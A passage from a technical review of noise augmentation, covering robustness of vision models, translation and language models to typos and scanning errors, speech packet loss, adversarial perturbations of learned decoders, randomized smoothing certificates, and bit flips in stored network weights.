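Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are generally a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models. However, they correlated raw scores, whereas Taori and colleagues removed the effect of general accuracy. A model that is better at labelling streets would score higher on both tests, so some of the 0.76 may have nothing to do with robustness. The low figure for fog matters especially for noise augmentation, because artificial fog is one of the corruptions on which noise augmentation does the most harm.

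### Large pretrained models

Much of this research used networks that are small and old by current standards. Engineers now often start with a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge collection of images, and adapt it to different tasks. No complete set of ImageNet-C scores seems to exist for the leading models of 2026, but partial results show that size and pretraining haven't removed the problem.

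*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compares accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and on photographs with shot noise.

| Model | Clean | Shot noise | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 56.3% | 70% |
| DeiT | 84.6% | 75.4% | 89% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 73.5% | 87% |
| CLIP | 68.3% | 44.1% | 65% |
| CLIP trained on synthetic images | 55.1% | 19.9% | 36% |

DeiT and DINOv2 are image Transformers, and CLIP is OpenAI's model for matching images with captions. CLIP kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the much older ResNet-50 did, so training on an enormous dataset doesn't guarantee robustness to noise. The version of CLIP trained on computer-generated images did far worse. The paper's explanation is that real photographs already include some noise and blur, while generated ones are too clean. Training on ordinary photos may therefore already provide a little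 noise augmentation.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on nine common types of image change, such as JPEG compression and brightness, and found them generally not robust. They propose a fine-tuning method that improves robustness without making the models less useful. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that on ImageNet-C's five-level severity scale, Gaussian noise noticeably lowers CLIP's accuracy from level 3 and shot noise from level 4. Its tests omit level 5 because the damage often hides the object completely.

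For models that answer questions about images, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated, so the most accurate model may not cope best with a bad camera. Within a model family, larger models do seem more robust. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the Transformers with the most capacity were among the most robust.

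CLIP dates from 2021, so its scores may understate what the newest models can do.

### Noise in reinforcement learning

Noise augmentation also has a recent use in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task many times and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely. If all the attempts are alike, the model has little to learn from comparing them. *NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) makes them more varied by showing a vision-language model both the clean image and a moderately distorted copy, then using the attempts from both in training.

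Training starts with stronger distortion and gradually reduces it, which keeps the later stages stable. The method worked on models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, using between 1,000 and 6,000 training examples. Its main purpose is to improve reasoning about images, so its success isn't direct evidence of robustness to noisy cameras or damaged files.

Robots need that robustness more directly because their cameras are exposed to changing light and dirt. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) covers vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. It notes that reinforcement learning has mainly improved these models in conditions similar to those they were trained in.

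Adding noise is harder in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training because there is no fixed right answer for each image. Some methods train a network to predict future reward, and they calculate the target for each prediction partly from the network's own estimate at the next step. Noise that corrupts this estimate also makes the target wrong. One earlier method that the paper describes therefore distorts the images used to make the prediction but not those used to calculate the target.

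## Does it work for text and speech?

Noise augmentation works for text, but the benefit depends on the kind of error and on how the model divides text into units. In one experiment, training on random character errors recovered half of the translation quality lost to real spelling mistakes. Large language models tuned on noisy instructions have gained much less. In speech recognition, hiding parts of the sound during training improves accuracy even on undamaged recordings.

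In text, a bit flip becomes a wrong character. Typists and scanners also swap, drop and add characters. Dropping or adding a character shifts the letters after it, much as a deleted bit shifts the rest of a message.

### Translating misspelled text

An early study found that translation systems mostly learn to handle only the errors they train on. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained a network that reads words letter by letter to translate TED talks into English. They damaged the text in several ways, including scrambling all the letters of each word and replacing one letter per word with one from a neighbouring key.

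They also collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, and replaced each word with a misspelling if they had found one for it. This changed about 40% of the German test words. The table gives results for German in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Training text | Clean | Scrambled | Keyboard typos | Real misspellings |
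|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Scrambled | 33.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.9 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Real misspellings | 25.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| All three kinds of error | 31.3 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on artificial errors barely helped with real ones. Training on all three kinds of error gave the best average but lowered performance on clean text by 3.5 points.

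The 34.6 for real misspellings probably overstates how well the network handles them. The German list covered only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each. Many of the same misspellings therefore appeared in both training and testing, and the network could have memorised them.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) got a much better result using only artificial errors. They left 60% of the training words clean. In the rest, they deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped a random character, making new errors on every pass through the data. On German talks with real misspellings in 39% of the words, this raised BLEU from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the points lost to the misspellings. The score on clean text fell by only 0.7.

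The gain was 8.0 points for French and 2.3 for Czech, again at the highest error rate. When only 2.4% of German words were misspelled, the gain was 0.2 points, so the method helps mainly with very messy text.

Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to deletions and insertions, which Belinkov and Bisk hadn't used in their artificial noise. Their tests support this. Leaving deletions out of the mixture lowered the German score from 23.3 to 15.0, while leaving out swaps lowered it only to 23.1. Training on replacements alone was slightly worse than training on clean text. Missing letters are also common in practice, making up about a third of a small sample of German errors that Belinkov and Bisk examined by hand.

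The clean words and newly generated errors may have helped too, since Belinkov and Bisk used one fixed noisy training set for each kind of error. The two teams also used different networks.

The same training made almost no difference on Reddit posts. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that these contain few spelling mistakes but plenty of slang, new words and emoticons. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) did report better translation of such posts when the training noise imitated social media specifically.

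Belinkov and Bisk tested the obvious alternative, running misspelled text through Google's spell checker before translating it with Google Translate. The German score rose from 18.6 to 25.0, still far below the 38.7 for clean text, and the Czech score fell slightly.

### Imitating a scanner

Scanning software, unlike a human typist, can produce as many errors as an engineer wants. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021), in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, used this to build a realistic error generator:

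1. They turned 10 million correct sentences into images, using 90 fonts and adding distortions.
2. They ran Tesseract, a widely used text-recognition program, on the images.
3. They trained a network to translate the correct sentences into Tesseract's faulty versions.
4. They used that network to damage the training text for other tasks.

They compared it with two simpler generators. One made random insertions, deletions and replacements at equal rates, and the other used a table of how often Tesseract confused each pair of characters. Both spread errors too evenly. Real scans have many perfect passages and a few that are barely legible, so their errors cluster, as they do on a bursty channel.

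The first task was to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The scores below combine the share of names found with the share of reported names that are correct. Tesseract 4 got about 16% of words wrong in this test, and Tesseract 3 about 23%.

| Training | Correct text | Tesseract 4 | Tesseract 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text only | 92.5 | 84.7 | 80.5 |
| Correct text only, with a spell checker in use | 92.5 | 85.8 | 82.2 |
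| Random errors | 92.4 | 88.0 | 85.6 |
| Confusion table | 92.6 | 88.6 | 85.3 |
| Learned errors | 92.8 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| Learned errors with a stability loss | 92.2 | 88.2 | 84.3 |

Plain random errors gave about 70% of the gain on Tesseract 4. The learned generator, which was trained on Tesseract 4, added 1.4 points there but had no advantage on the older version. On human typos, all three generators raised the score from 88.8 to about 90.8.

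The last row of the table uses a different loss. With *x* as the correct sentence, *x̃* as its damaged copy and *y* as the right answer, data augmentation minimises

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *L*(*f*(*x̃*), *y*),

while stability training minimises

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x̃*)),

where *D* measures how much the two outputs differ. Stability training therefore teaches the network to give the same answer for both copies, even if that answer is wrong. This may be why augmentation generally did better.

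On the second task, labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on, augmentation with learned errors lowered accuracy from 96.96% to 96.76% on correct text but raised it from 87.0% to 93.7% on Tesseract 4 output. At those rates, augmentation raises overall accuracy if more than about 3% of the text comes from scans this poor.

Namysl and colleagues got their best results on scanned news text by applying noise earlier, in the language model that supplies the network's word representations. They retrained that model on Tesseract's output, then trained the name finder with plain random errors. It scored 90.1 on Tesseract 4 output and 87.3 on Tesseract 3 output, with almost no loss on correct text.

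### Tokens and bytes

For most language models, a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelled version usually isn't on the list, so the tokenizer breaks it into unrelated pieces. A model that reads bytes receives one changed byte and the rest of the word intact.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured this effect on five families of tokenizers. With 10% of characters damaged, each changed character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average. Deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7.

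Clustered damage did less harm than scattered damage. When Tao and colleagues damaged the same share of characters in runs of 12 instead of singly, the number of token changes fell by half. Several errors in one token count as one change, just as several bit errors in one byte of a Reed–Solomon code count as one error.

They also gave a character-level model and three token models the same training, then tested how well each judged whether two sentences had similar meanings. With 10% of characters replaced, the character-level model kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the token models kept 49% to 55%.

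*ByT5* (2021) introduced the byte-level model that Yue and colleagues later used in their decoder, and compared it with mT5, a token model of the same size. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, in many languages. On clean text, mT5 scored 81.1% and ByT5 79.7%. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost to different kinds of damage, with and without the same damage in the final stage of training.

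| Damage | mT5, not trained on it | mT5, trained on it | ByT5, not trained on it | ByT5, trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters dropped | 18.3 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 8.2 |
| Characters repeated | 12.3 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| All capitals | 8.1 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Random capitals | 19.2 | 25.7 | 5.9 | 1.5 |

Switching from tokens to bytes helped about as much as noise training, or more, and combining the two worked best. Noise training made mT5 worse on random capitals. *MANTa* (2022) similarly found that byte-level models coped with random byte errors after training on them, while the token model T5 still deteriorated quickly as the error rate rose. Without noise training, however, all the models in that test did about equally well.

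Reading bytes takes more computation because the sequences are longer. ByT5 took about a third longer to train than mT5, and on the sentence task it ran 6 to 10 times slower. Newer designs reduce this cost by grouping bytes inside the network. Several of them have also beaten token models on damaged versions of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage:

- *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) reports an average lead of 8 points over a token model trained on the same data.
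- *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) also found byte-level models more robust, although they had trained only on clean text.
- *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) scored 39.7% on text in capitals, compared with 29.6% for a token model based on Llama 3.2. Guessing would get 25%.

*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) tested a model that combines byte-level and word-level processing. It found that capital letters reduced a token model's accuracy three times as much as they reduced this model's.

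The advantage looks much smaller on realistic errors. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, including one that read bytes. They tested the models on simple questions that native speakers had altered with typos, scanning errors and spacing mistakes. The byte-level model lost 14% of its accuracy in English and 18% in four other languages, compared with averages of 15% and 21% for all 14 models. The model using TokenMonster, a tokenizer with an unusual algorithm, lost only 10% in English.

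The amount of damage probably explains much of the difference. Dropping 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, far more than ordinary typing does. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) notes that byte-level models still consistently struggle to match token models in training efficiency and general performance. Robustness alone may therefore not justify switching to a byte-level model for lightly damaged text.

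### Large language models

Large models can cope well with unfamiliar tokens. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models school maths problems with every character as a separate token. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B's fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

Extra characters did more harm. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a random invisible character after every real one, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, but DeepSeek-Reasoner's fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%. Telling Qwen3-30B to remove the noise before answering raised its accuracy to 72.8%, so a model that can follow such an instruction can recover some accuracy without being trained on noisy text.

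Ordinary typos still affect large models, though. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 models on simulated typing mistakes based on the keyboards of different languages, and both small and large models performed noticeably worse. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't make the models more robust.

Two recent experiments on noise training had quite different results. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on damaged text to judge whether film reviews were positive. Accuracy improved by 5% at 10% noise and by 19% at 30% noise, with no loss on clean text.

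In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tuned four Qwen and Llama models on about 123,000 instructions, either clean or damaged. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, damaging every test instruction lowered the scores of the models tuned on clean instructions by 5 to 7 points. Tuning on damaged instructions instead recovered 0.1 to 1.4 of those points.

Misspelling was one of six kinds of damage in that experiment. The others deleted, inserted, replaced or shuffled words. A misspelled word usually keeps enough letters to identify it, but a deleted word may leave nothing to recover it from. For example, the word "correct" was missing from one damaged instruction about the order of adjectives, and the model got the answer wrong.

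Typos in the training text, at least, seem to do little harm. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), putting typos in the inputs of 40% of examples lowered Qwen2's accuracy at judging reviews only from 94.4% to 94.2%, while giving 40% of examples the wrong label cut it to 57.7%. Noise augmentation relies on this difference between the effects of corrupted inputs and wrong labels.

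Language models can also repair scanned text before another program uses it, but weaker ones may add mistakes. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max improved text from historical newspapers the most. Qwen3 32B often inserted extra text and raised the share of wrong characters in one program's output from 3.66% to 4.80%.

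Models that read the page image directly can have a similar problem. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) found that a general vision-language model tended to produce plausible text and could silently modernise old spellings. A specialised text-recognition model stayed closer to the letters on the page, but on long or damaged lines one error could lead to more.

### Speech and lost packets

Internet calls send speech in numbered packets, each typically holding about 20 milliseconds of sound. The receiver uses the numbers to identify missing packets, so a lost packet is an erasure, meaning an error at a known position, and several lost in a row form a burst. The receiver has to fill the gap almost immediately, usually from the sound before it. A 20-millisecond gap often falls within a single speech sound, which a neural network can continue, but a 200-millisecond gap can remove a whole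 syllable, which the network has to guess.

SpecAugment, which Google researchers introduced in 2019, uses a related kind of damage to train speech recognition models. It blanks out random blocks of time and random bands of frequency in a spectrogram, a grid showing how strong each frequency is at each moment, and keeps the correct transcript. One of its standard settings hides up to a second of sound at a time.

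A network trained with SpecAugment got 6.8% of words wrong on the harder test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, without a separate language model. The best earlier system of a more traditional design got 7.5% wrong. The recordings had no missing packets, so the result shows that masking improves ordinary speech recognition but doesn't measure how well masking protects against lost packets.

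An engineer can train a network to fill gaps by removing packets from clean speech and using the original sound as the right answer. The pattern of losses matters. If 10% of packets are lost independently, a gap of six or more packets occurs about once in six hours of speech. If the same share is lost in bursts averaging five packets, with a fixed chance of ending after each packet, such a gap occurs about every three seconds. Training on independent losses would therefore include almost no long gaps.

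A simulated burst model can supply those gaps, but real networks may not follow it. Engineers can instead record which packets go missing in real calls, as Microsoft did for a packet-loss challenge in 2022. Recorded noise is easier to reuse for speech than for text. Packet loss depends mostly on the network and hardly at all on the words spoken, so an engineer can apply one recorded pattern to any clean speech. Spelling mistakes depend on the word, so a list of real ones is little help with words that aren't on it. Random deletions and insertions can cover those words. Noise recorded from one source may still suit another poorly. For example, scanner errors learned from Tesseract 4 were a poor match for Tesseract 3.

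## Does noise training protect against errors chosen by an adversary?

Noise training gives some protection against errors chosen by an adversary, but much less than it gives against random ones. In a 2026 test, decoders trained on ordinary channel noise failed far more often under chosen disturbances than under random ones of equal strength. Randomized smoothing can turn accuracy on noisy inputs into a guarantee against chosen errors. For bit flips, though, the guarantee covers very few errors unless the network can tolerate heavy noise.

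### Random errors and worst-case errors

Shannon treated errors as random and studied how often decoding fails, while Hamming studied how many errors a code can always correct, wherever they occur. Noise training fits Shannon's model because it minimises the average loss over random damage. A damage pattern that makes the network fail but almost never occurs barely affects that average.

Suppose a network repairs all but one in a million patterns of six flips in a 64-bit block. It handles random flips very well. But there are about 75 million such patterns, so the network fails to repair about 75 of them, and an adversary has to find only one of those.

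Even an ideal decoder tolerates fewer errors when an adversary chooses them than when they are random. By the earlier estimate for the version 3-L QR code, a maximum-likelihood decoder would repair 96% of random patterns of 19 flips. If the code behaves like a randomly chosen one, each codeword probably has a neighbour that differs from it in only about 20 bits. An adversary who flips 11 of those 20 bits brings the received string closer to the neighbour than to the original, so the decoder gets the message wrong every time.

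### Learned decoders under chosen disturbances

Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) tested ECCT and CrossMPT, the two Transformer decoders built around a code's parity checks, in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*. They trained both on Gaussian noise at levels from 2 to 8 dB, then added a small extra disturbance to the received signal. The table gives the average number of blocks per failure at 6 dB on LDPC(49,24), a code with 24 message bits in each 49-bit block.

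| Added to the received signal | ECCT | CrossMPT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,100 | 50,000 |
| Random noise | 2,000 | 9,800 |
| One chosen disturbance, the same for every block | 270 | 640 |
| A disturbance chosen for each block | 15 | 26 |

CrossMPT was the better decoder in every row, but its performance also dropped the most. A disturbance chosen for each block made it fail almost 400 times as often as random noise of the same nominal strength did. The drop was smaller on noisier channels. At 4 dB, CrossMPT went from one failure in 89 blocks to one in 10.

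To choose a disturbance for each block, an attacker must know the received signal, including its noise, which is a strong assumption. The fixed disturbance is more realistic because it doesn't depend on the block. Lei and colleagues point out that steady interference or a hardware fault could have a similar form.

The strength of the disturbances is uncertain. The paper limits their length (the square root of the sum of the squared values) to 0.001 times that of the received signal, but also describes them as having one-thousandth of the signal's energy. Energy is proportional to the square of length, so the two descriptions differ by a factor of 1,000 in energy.

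Neither stated strength fits the results for random noise. Even at the higher strength, the extra noise would strengthen the channel's own noise by only about 0.5%. CrossMPT failed on one block in 1,500 at 5 dB and one in 50,000 at 6 dB, so the extra noise should have raised the failure rate at 6 dB to about one in 46,000, not one in 9,800. Either the disturbances were stronger than stated or the tests differed in some other way. If the random and chosen disturbances had the same strength, the gap between their failure rates, one in 9,800 and one in 26, is better evidence of the adversary's effect than the change from one in 50,000 to one in 26.

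Lei and colleagues also tested other decoders on disturbances chosen to make ECCT fail, using LDPC(121,60) at 6 dB. Sum-product is the standard form of belief propagation, and min-sum is a simpler approximation of it.

| Decoder | Nothing added | Random noise | Chosen against ECCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | 11,000 | 3,600 | 17 |
| CrossMPT | 17,000 | 3,800 | 55 |
| Min-sum | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,300 |
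| Sum-product | 15,000 | 14,000 | 10,000 |

The disturbances harmed CrossMPT almost as much as ones chosen against CrossMPT itself, which caused one failure per 30 blocks. They had little effect on the classical decoders. The two Transformers therefore seem to share weaknesses that belief propagation doesn't have.

The experiment included no disturbances chosen against the classical decoders, so it doesn't show that they resist adversaries in general. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because the two groups may not have faced equal disturbances. Random noise hurt sum-product about as much as the stated energy predicts, but it hurt the Transformers far more. A fair comparison would choose disturbances for each decoder separately and check their strength.

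### Why errors in noise imply errors nearby

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that such inputs exist because networks make mistakes on inputs with random noise added.

The simplest case is a network whose right and wrong answers are separated by a flat boundary. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value of an image, and suppose the network gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. The nearest wrong answer is then at distance

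σ · Q⁻¹(μ),

where Q⁻¹(μ) is again the number of standard deviations that a bell-shaped quantity exceeds with probability μ. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value typically moves the image a distance of about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5. The nearest misclassified image is less than one-twentieth as far away. Random noise spreads its changes over thousands of directions, so only a small part of the change points towards the decision boundary, while an adversary can put the whole change in that direction.

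Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors they could locate were usually at about the distance this formula predicts. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a network gets a share μ of noisy images wrong, at least half of all noisy images are within σ · Q⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the boundary's shape. A flat boundary is the best case in the sense that it reaches this limit.

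The theorem also applies to channel decoders, so part of the loss in the 2026 test was unavoidable. For example, suppose a decoder for a 49-bit code fails once in 50,000 blocks at 6 dB. If an adversary can add one-thousandth of the signal's energy, and always adds it in the most damaging way, the decoder must fail at least once in about 6,700 blocks, whatever its design.

Lowering the error rate on noisy inputs moves the nearest errors further away, but only slowly. Doubling the distance in the image example would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million. Noise training doesn't come close to that on photographs. One of Ford and colleagues' networks, trained with σ = 0.15, classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

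They conclude that training on Gaussian noise "moderately improves" robustness to changes chosen by an adversary. Adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to each example and trains on them, moved the nearest errors further from the original inputs. Noise training improved accuracy in heavy noise more than adversarial training did.

Accuracy in noise is also a useful test of a claimed defence. Several published defences had made harmful changes harder to find without eliminating them, and none of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The test isn't perfect, because one adversarially trained digit classifier resisted small chosen changes without improving its accuracy in noise.

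### Gaps in the training noise

An adversary can also look for damage that the training noise rarely or never produced. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with tokens in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. A tokenizer normally splits text in one fixed way, but other splits spell the same text. For example, "revolution" may be one token, or the four tokens "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". When a one-billion-parameter Llama model had trained only on the usual splits, random alternative splits lowered its accuracy by 29.8%.

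Training on random splits largely fixed this. But StochasTok, a popular method of generating random splits, favours some and can't produce others. Models trained with it performed well on random splits but significantly worse on adversarial ones than models trained on splits drawn uniformly. The same is probably true of bit flips. If the training set contains only scattered flips, or only bursts that start on a byte boundary, an adversary can choose from many patterns the network has hardly seen.

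### Turning noise training into a guarantee

Testing can't show that no harmful change exists, because a better search might find one. Randomized smoothing gives a proof instead, by adding noise when the network is used as well as when it is trained:

1. Train a network on noisy inputs.
2. When a new input arrives, make many noisy copies of it.
3. Run the network on each copy.
4. Output the most common answer.

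The network plus the vote is called the smoothed classifier. A small change to the input only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. The proof depends only on the size of the majority, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the method therefore works with any classifier, without modification.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for a smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. If a share *a* of the noisy copies gets the winning answer, no change to the input shorter than σ · Q⁻¹(1 − *a*) can alter that answer. This is the same formula as for a flat boundary. With σ = 0.1 and 99% agreement, the distance is 0.23.

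On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier was provably right on 49% of photographs for any change of length less than 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, would alter each colour value by about a third of one brightness step. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) improved the guarantees by adversarially training the network whose predictions on noisy copies are counted in the vote, so noise training alone doesn't give the best guarantees.

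### Deriving the guarantee for one flip

For bit strings, the noise flips each bit of an input *x* with probability *p*. Suppose the network gives its most common answer on a fraction *a* of the noisy copies. If an adversary flips one bit of *x* to produce *x*′, the smoothed classifier makes its noisy copies from *x*′ instead.

The two inputs differ in one position, so every noisy copy matches either *x* or *x*′ there. The noise treats all the other positions identically.

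| Value of the noisy copy at the changed bit | Probability starting from *x* | Probability starting from *x*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Same as *x* | 1 − *p* | *p* |
| Same as *x*′ | *p* | 1 − *p* |

In the worst case, the network's top answers are concentrated on copies that match *x*, because the flip makes those copies rare. They can account for at most 1 − *p* of the share *a*. If *a* is larger than that, the remaining *a* − 1 + *p* must come from copies that match *x*′, which become (1 − *p*)/*p* times as common after the flip. The top answer therefore keeps a share of at least

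*p* + (*a* − 1 + *p*)(1 − *p*)/*p*.

With *p* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.95, this is 0.2 + 0.15 × 4 = 0.8. The top answer still has a clear majority, so no single flip can change the output.

The expression simplifies to

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)/*p*.

Each chosen flip can multiply the share of other answers by at most (1 − *p*)/*p*. In the example, one flip can raise that share from 5% to at most 20%. The table shows how often the noisy copies must agree for the top answer to keep its majority.

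| Flip rate in the noise | Factor per chosen flip | Agreement needed for one flip | Agreement needed for two flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 99.5% | 99.995% |
| 5% | 19 | 97.4% | 99.86% |
| 10% | 9 | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 4 | 87.5% | 96.9% |

A low flip rate certifies little robustness because most noisy copies keep the adversary's change. At a rate of 1%, the noise undoes a chosen flip in only one copy out of 100, so the vote mostly reflects the network's answer to the altered input. A higher rate hides the change better, but the network must still answer correctly despite the extra noise.

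Sampling is also needed to measure how often the classifier gives the same answer on noisy copies of an input. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) used 100,000 copies per input and a confidence level of 99.9%. At a 1% flip rate, this wouldn't be enough to certify robustness to two flips, even if the classifier gave the same answer on all 100,000 copies.

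### Certificates on real data

Lee and colleagues developed the general method behind this calculation and tested it on handwritten digits with every pixel set to black or white. Their smoothed network was provably right on 92.1% of digits after any one pixel flip, 77.4% after any two and 9.7% after any seven.

Direct tests of every possible flip and pair of flips, about 307,000 pairs per digit, showed that the network classified 95.4% of digits correctly after the worst single flip and 92.6% after the worst pair. The certificate guarantees lower accuracy because it assumes the worst network that could have produced the same vote. Checking every set of seven flips would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ tests per digit, so beyond a few flips the certificate is usually the only proof available.

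Using the same flip rate for every bit also causes a problem in data made mostly of 0s, because it can add more false 1s than there are real ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of a network of 2,810 items, in which each possible link is one bit. The average item has six real links, and a flip rate of only 1% would add about 28 false ones. The paper's method uses separate rates for the two kinds of flip, so it can delete many 1s while adding few. It also makes the certificates much faster to compute.

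Besides flipping bits, an adversary can insert, delete or replace tokens in a text. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) certify text classifiers against all three changes, using noise that only deletes tokens. If an adversary inserts a word, random deletion sometimes removes it, leaving a text that random deletion could also have produced from the original. The deletion rate rises with length because longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and stay understandable. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the approach to inputs that combine discrete data, such as text, with continuous data.

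For an error-correcting code, smoothing is a poor substitute for a decoder with a guaranteed correction radius. The heaviest flip test on the version 3-L QR code used a flip rate of about 3.4%, at which each flip an adversary chooses can multiply the rate of wrong answers by up to 29. To certify seven flips at that rate, the network could fail on at most about three in 100 billion noisy copies. Standard decoding repairs any seven flips without sampling. Smoothing is more useful for tasks that have no such code, like recognising an image or sorting text by topic.

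### Flips in stored weights

Engineers prepare a network for flips in its stored weights by corrupting the weights during training, as Hirtzlin and colleagues did with one-bit weights. *On Mitigating Random and Adversarial Bit Errors* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) extended this to weights of several bits, where flipping the top bit can change a weight by half its range. Stutz and colleagues kept the weights within a narrow range and trained on the loss both with and without random flips. Tolerating a 1% flip rate could let a chip run at a lower voltage and use about 30% less memory energy. They also reported that training on adversarially chosen flips significantly improved robustness, while He and colleagues argued at about the same time that such training doesn't help. Stutz and colleagues say their search for harmful flips is very sensitive to its settings, which might explain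 the disagreement.

Random flips can also make large models fail, though rarely. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped 0.03% of the weight bits (roughly 200,000) in OPT-125M, a small language model. Most of the 500 trials barely affected the model, but 26 ruined its ability to predict text. A single flip was enough to cause each failure they traced. It hit a weight that multiplies an unusually large internal value, which magnified the error. Their remedy spreads such values over many positions and needs no retraining, which is expensive for large models. Error-correcting memory can repair many single flips, but it may fail to correct several flips in one weight. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found that two flips in the same weight lowered a model's average score to 61.9, compared with 64.0 for one flip.

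Nobody seems to have shown that training on noisy inputs protects stored weights. *Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks* (Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that in a network with one-bit weights and signals, flipping a neuron's input has the same effect as flipping the matching weight, except in the first layer. But noise training corrupts only the data entering the network, and the paper's experiment didn't include noisy inputs. The closest test is a master's thesis, *Robustness and resilience of deep neural networks* (2022), which used adversarially chosen inputs instead of random noise. Training on these inputs sometimes made networks less tolerant of random weight flips, because it lowered their accuracy even before any flips. Training on weight flips made networks more robust to adversarial inputs.
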